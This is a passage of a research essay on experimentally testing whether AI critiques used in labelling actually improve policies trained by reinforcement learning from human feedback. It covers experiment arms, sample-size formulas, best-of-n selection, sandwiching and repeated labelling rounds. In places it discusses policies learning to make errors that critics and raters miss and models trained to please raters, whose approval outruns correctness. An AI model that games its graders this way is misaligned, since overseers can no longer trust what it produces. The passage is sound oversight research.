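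AI-only labelling therefore weakens the case for assisted labels most where programs can check the answers or AI judges are clearly more accurate than people. Even then, it remains uncertain whether better judgments produce better policies. Sodhi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether removing an unwanted preference from a rubric would reliably improve a policy trained with it. They call for experiments that edit the rubric, train a policy against the revised judge and check whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems appearing. A developer who replaces raters with AI graders would still need the end-to-end comparison that the CriticGPT team could not afford, but could run it without paying for thousands of hours of labelling.

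## How the effect on policies could be measured

To test the whole claim, researchers could train policies on labels that differ only in how they were produced, then have independent experts count the errors in the policies' outputs. Code is a good place to start because experts can often confirm a suspected bug by running the program. Suppose a laboratory collects 10,000 requests for short Python programs with security or reliability requirements, as in the `/safedir` example, and samples two programs for each request from the same starting policy.

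### Five sets of labels

The laboratory then collects five sets of labels for the same 10,000 pairs, and each set forms one arm of the experiment.

| Arm | Who chooses the better program |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | One rater without AI help |
| Assisted | One rater who sees critiques of both programs |
| Equal cost | As many unassisted raters per pair as the assisted arm's budget would pay for |
| Critic alone | The critic, working from the same critiques |
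| Expert | Specialists with ample time |

The difference between the assisted and unassisted arms measures how critiques affect the policy when the number of pairs stays the same. The equal-cost arm tests whether critiques improve the policy more than spending the same money on extra unassisted labels. If an assisted label takes 20 minutes and an unassisted one takes 10, two unassisted raters in the equal-cost arm judge each pair, and both labels go into training.

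Comparing the assisted arm with the critic alone shows what the rater adds. Without the critic-alone arm, a rater who just passes on the critic's verdict would look useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged with AI help, and neither found an overall advantage for the forms of help it tested. According to the paper, no known public test has shown a more elaborate method beating letting people question a modern frontier model.

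The expert arm shows how far the policy can improve with better labels. If the unassisted policy makes subtle errors in 20% of its outputs, the assisted one in 16% and the expert one in 12%, critiques have produced half the improvement that expert labels did. If expert labels hardly improve the policy, the problem is probably in the reward model or the policy training, and a null result in the assisted arm would be only weak evidence about critiques.

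The laboratory should randomly assign each rater to one arm for the whole study. In the Skywork comparison, the same raters worked under all three conditions, which kept differences between raters from affecting the comparison. But a rater who has read hundreds of critiques may keep looking for the same flaws after losing access to them, which would make the unassisted labels too good. Raters also need a few weeks of practice before their labels count, because practice substantially changed the results of Jain and colleagues. Every rater must choose one of the two programs, so that assistance can affect the quality of the training pairs but not their number.

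### Several reward models and policies per arm

Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can choose different outputs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed almost equally well on data similar to their training data. When two of them started from separately pretrained language models, they gave their highest scores to different outputs in best-of-16 sampling more than half the time. Their disagreement tended to grow during policy training, because the policy adapted to the one reward model used to train it.

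Two policies trained against the same reward model share its quirks, so they are not independent repeats. With $R$ reward models and $P$ policies for each, the variance of an arm's average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\pi}^2}{RP}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2$ is the variance due to the reward model and $\sigma_{\pi}^2$ is the variance due to policy training. A laboratory that can afford eight policies per arm should therefore train eight reward models and one policy against each. Eight policies trained against one reward model would leave the first term as large as before.

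Training the reward models from unrelated base models would capture more of this variation, but it could also harm the policies, given Malik and colleagues' findings on mismatched base models. A reasonable compromise is to vary the random seed and data order within one model family, then repeat the main comparison in a second family.

The result can also depend on when the policies are compared. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, both assistants trained for 250,000 episodes, but the one without human labels learned 2.5 times as fast on chat tasks. At a single early step, a policy that learns faster could look better even if it doesn't end up better. The experts could instead judge each policy at two or three Kullback-Leibler divergences from the starting policy, chosen in advance.

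### What to measure

Accuracy on held-out expert comparisons tests the reward models before any policy training. The pairs should include outputs from the trained policies, since the reward models have to score these during optimisation. Accuracy is only a rough guide to policy quality. For generative reward models, *R-Align* found that a score that also depends on whether the model's reasons are sound predicts policy quality much better. On one benchmark, its correlation with policy quality was 0.947. Ordinary reward models give no reasons, so using this score would require generative ones.

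The laboratory should also measure types of error that the critic was not trained to find. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs in its training data. To test whether such gaps affect policies, the laboratory could remove some types of error, such as race conditions, from the critic's training examples and count them separately in the policies' final outputs.

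An average can hide these gaps. Suppose that 10% of the unassisted policy's outputs have an error of a type the critic can recognise, another 10% have an error of a type it can't, and no output has both. Training on assisted labels reduces the first group to 4% but raises the second to 14%, perhaps because raters trust programs that the critic has not criticised. The total share of outputs with errors falls from 20% to 18%, which looks like a small improvement.

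The main outcome is the share of programs that contain a subtle flaw. Experts first look for real flaws. For each one they find, five new raters examine the program without help and within the usual time limit, and the flaw counts as subtle if at most two of them notice it. The experts should also record how many programs do what the user asked, because a policy could avoid flaws by writing programs that do very little.

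Finally, the laboratory should compare rater approval with correctness. If new, unassisted raters approve 80% of a policy's outputs but only 60% are correct, the gap is 20 points. Different mistakes can produce the same gap. For example, raters might approve 25 of the 40 wrong outputs in every hundred and reject 5 of the 60 correct ones, making 30 mistakes. The share of wrong outputs that raters approve, 62.5% in this example, is therefore more informative than the gap alone. This share also rose when Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to please raters.

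### Why the final judges cannot use the critic

In the example with known and unknown error types, judges who relied on the same critic would see errors fall from 10% to 4% and report a 60% reduction. The true reduction, from 20% to 18%, is only 10%. The assisted policy makes more of the errors that the critic misses, so those are the ones judges most need to find.

By running the code to check each complaint, the judges could reject all the critic's false alarms, but they would still miss every error it never mentioned. Other models from the same family may miss similar errors. Test suites, debuggers and programs that try thousands of random inputs are safer tools, provided that the judges use them equally in every arm. The judges should not know which arm an output came from, and they should not be the experts who supplied labels for the expert arm.

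Existing studies rarely keep evaluation this separate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* scored its policies with a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 both to build websites from written requirements and to judge them, although people also scored the websites that worked. These choices make sense when human judgment is expensive, but a model's approval is weak evidence that an output is free of errors the model itself might make or overlook.

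### How many outputs and training runs

The required sample size depends on several assumptions. Suppose that the unassisted policies make subtle errors in 20% of outputs and the assisted ones in 16%. The laboratory accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of outputs per arm:

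$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.16$ are the assumed error rates. The values $z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{1-\beta} = 0.84$ come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1600 + 0.1344)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}440$$

This would be enough if each arm had only one possible policy. In practice, training again on the same labels produces a different error rate. If the rates of policies in one arm have a standard deviation of $s = 2$ percentage points, also an assumption, the number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference of $\delta = 4$ points is

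$$m = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, s^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 4}{16} \approx 4$$

That figure treats each run's error rate as known exactly. Experts judge only a sample of $k$ outputs from each run, which adds sampling error:

$$m = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\left[2s^2 + \dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{k}\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

In this formula, $s$ is a proportion, 0.02.

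| Outputs judged per run | Runs per arm | Outputs judged per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 8 | 2,880 |
| 720 | 6 | 4,320 |
| 1,440 | 5 | 7,200 |

Dividing the original 1,440 outputs among four runs is therefore not enough. The best choice depends on whether training or expert time costs more. At 50 minutes per output, judging even the smallest number of outputs in the table would take 2,400 hours per arm, in addition to the labelling.

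These formulas are slightly optimistic because they assume that the laboratory knows $s$, whereas a t-test estimates it from the runs. With four runs per arm, a t-test has only about a 65% chance of detecting the four-point fall, even without sampling error. A fifth run raises that chance to about 79%, and one extra run in each row of the table has a similar effect. Using the same test prompts in every arm would also improve the chance of detection, since differences in the prompts' difficulty would partly cancel out.

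Published results give a rough idea of whether a standard deviation of two points is realistic. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning for code three times per condition. The standard deviation of the pass rate was below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and between 0.7 and 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Failure rates varied more, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.3 points in the examples it gives. Before allowing for sampling error, the experiment would need two runs per arm at 1.3 points and 11 at 3.3 points. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise, so the laboratory should begin with several unassisted runs and then recalculate the sample size.

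Other results show that comparisons based on too few runs can be unreliable. In *Why2Speak* (2026), runs with the same reward differed from each other by more than the two rewards being compared did, and one measured effect changed sign between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance behind the usual error bars. *SD-Search* (2026) had a clearer result, an average gain of 2.4 points over another reinforcement learning method with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five runs, but it still calls five runs a modest sample.

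Direct preference optimisation might reduce the number of runs needed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that this method generally made results less sensitive to the random seed than other training methods did, although its tests concerned political opinions rather than bugs. But using it would remove the separate reward model, so the experiment could no longer show at which step an improvement was lost.

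Detecting a smaller effect would take many more outputs. A fall from 20% to 18% requires about 6,040 per arm, or 16 runs before accounting for sampling error. Imperfect judges also increase the number needed. If experts find only 80% of the errors in both arms, the observed rates are 16% and 12.8%, and the first calculation rises from 1,440 outputs to about 1,890. The laboratory should also name one main comparison in advance, because treating four as equally important, with a 1.25% significance threshold for each, would raise the 1,440 to about 2,050.

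### Relabelling and inserted errors

Relabelling an existing dataset avoids the need to write prompts and sample outputs. The old labels can serve as the unassisted comparison only if the new raters have similar skills, instructions and time limits to the original raters. Otherwise, the laboratory has to collect new labels both with and without critiques. The programs in the dataset may also come from a weaker model whose mistakes are easy to see, in which case raters would make few errors for critiques to correct.

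A laboratory could reduce the labelling further by relabelling only the pairs in which the critic reports a serious flaw, with and without the critique on screen. If the critic flags a tenth of the pairs, this cuts the labelling by 90%. But it leaves out the pairs in which the critic reports nothing, so it cannot show whether this falsely reassures raters and leads them to miss race conditions.

A programmer can deliberately add one bug to a sound program and ask raters to choose between the two versions, so the right answer is known in advance. The same pairs can test the reward models, because the two programs differ in little except the bug. Researchers can also use them to calculate the agent score difference, which measures how strongly a judge's verdict rewards honesty.

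Researchers can test labels and reward models with mistakes that people insert, but a trained policy may make different kinds of mistakes. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle bugs, which might produce more natural errors. Researchers would then have to check that the bug-writing model doesn't insert only the kinds of bugs the critic recognizes.

### Best-of-n instead of policy training

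Best-of-n sampling can test, without reinforcement learning, whether better labels lead to better outputs. The laboratory samples 16 programs for each test prompt from the starting policy, scores them with each reward model, and asks the experts to judge the program each model scores highest. When several reward models give the same program the highest score, the experts need to judge it only once.

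Saunders and colleagues describe this use of best-of-n in an appendix. If selecting summaries with a model that predicts flaws produces better ones, the model has learned a useful reward. Selecting by critique severity, as judged by a person, tests the training signal from critiques in the same way. They generated summaries and critiques with the same model and used human rankings to compare the selected summary with a random one.

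Using critiques to choose among four summaries worked consistently better than choosing between two, but choosing among eight may have been worse than choosing among four. The results were noisy, and larger models did not benefit more from this selection. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that their critiques did not robustly distinguish good outputs from bad ones. A decline after only eight samples would be an early warning of over-optimisation that a laboratory could detect without training a policy.

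The experiment doesn't establish the value of assisted labels, because a person judged the critiques during selection. The best-of-n comparison should therefore select outputs with each arm's reward model, without access to the critiques.

Results from best-of-n may not carry over to policy training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the chosen outputs. They also trained policies with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as each suited the policy it trained. Assisted labels could therefore produce a clear gain in best-of-n that disappears after reinforcement learning. However, the tests measured general skills, so policies with similar average scores could still differ in how often they make subtle errors.

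Best-of-n also stays close to the starting policy. Choosing the best of $n$ samples moves the distribution of outputs by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and only 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning can go much further and make common what the starting policy almost never did. If a reward model has a weakness that only very unusual programs can exploit, best-of-16 will probably never find it.

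### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 to test methods of supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for ordinary raters but not for experts. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure. Non-experts try to train or direct a model without help from experts, and they stop when they are confident that it works. Experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision. If the non-experts have failed, the researchers change the method and start again.

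The five-arm experiment applies this idea to critiques, with raters as the non-experts and the expert arm as the standard. Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which participants could talk to a fixed model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. On exam questions and questions about long stories, participants using the model were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been without it.

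Keeping the model fixed leaves out two of the three steps of the claim, the reward model and the policy. Bowman and colleagues consider success in this setting nearly as informative as success in the full one, because people could use the better answers to train the model later. That reasoning is weaker for critiques, because the open question is whether the later training would benefit from them.

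Raters also have to be reliably worse than experts. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each task from the main results for being too good. On the exam questions, the excluded participant was right 84% of the time without help, compared with 57% for the others. The approach will also become harder to use as models improve, because experts will be able to catch the model's mistakes on fewer tasks.

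Zhou and colleagues used sandwiching to help non-experts specify a website. Their system asked structured questions instead of relying on open conversation, and with GPT-5 this raised the share of requirements met from 50.3% to 67.0%. They also trained the system by reinforcement learning on users' feedback. But most of the users were simulated, and language models wrote the requirements and did most of the judging. Critique researchers could also save money by simulating raters, but they would not learn how real raters respond to a critic.

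### Repeated rounds

None of these cheaper methods measures what happens when a policy trains on assisted labels, produces new outputs, and assisted raters label those. The five-arm experiment doesn't measure this either if it stops after one round. When a developer collects labels continually, each round gives the policy another chance to move towards errors that both the critic and the raters miss.

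In the earlier example, one round of assisted labelling reduced known types of error from 10% to 4% of outputs and raised unknown types from 10% to 14%. Suppose each later round changes both by the same factors.

| Outputs with an error | Known types | Unknown types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before assisted labelling | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| After one round | 4% | 14% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 1.6% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
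| After three rounds | 0.6% | 27.4% | 28.1% |

If a study stopped after the first round, the method would look beneficial, although it does harm from the second round on. The numbers are invented, and the opposite could also happen. Unassisted raters have blind spots that a policy can learn to exploit, so critiques might help more in later rounds than in the first.

To find out, the laboratory would sample new pairs from each arm's policies, label them by that arm's method, and train the reward models and policies again. Three rounds would roughly triple the cost of labelling. The arms would also label different pairs after the first round, because their policies would write different programs. Every arm would therefore label a small common set of new pairs in each round, to show whether raters' accuracy was changing. The experts' counts would show the combined effect on the policies.

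The laboratory must also decide whether to update the critic between rounds. A fixed critic makes the experiment easier to interpret, but developers would probably retrain theirs when they discovered a new kind of error. They can retrain it only for errors somebody has noticed, so the experts should not reveal their findings to the people who train the critic until after the last round.
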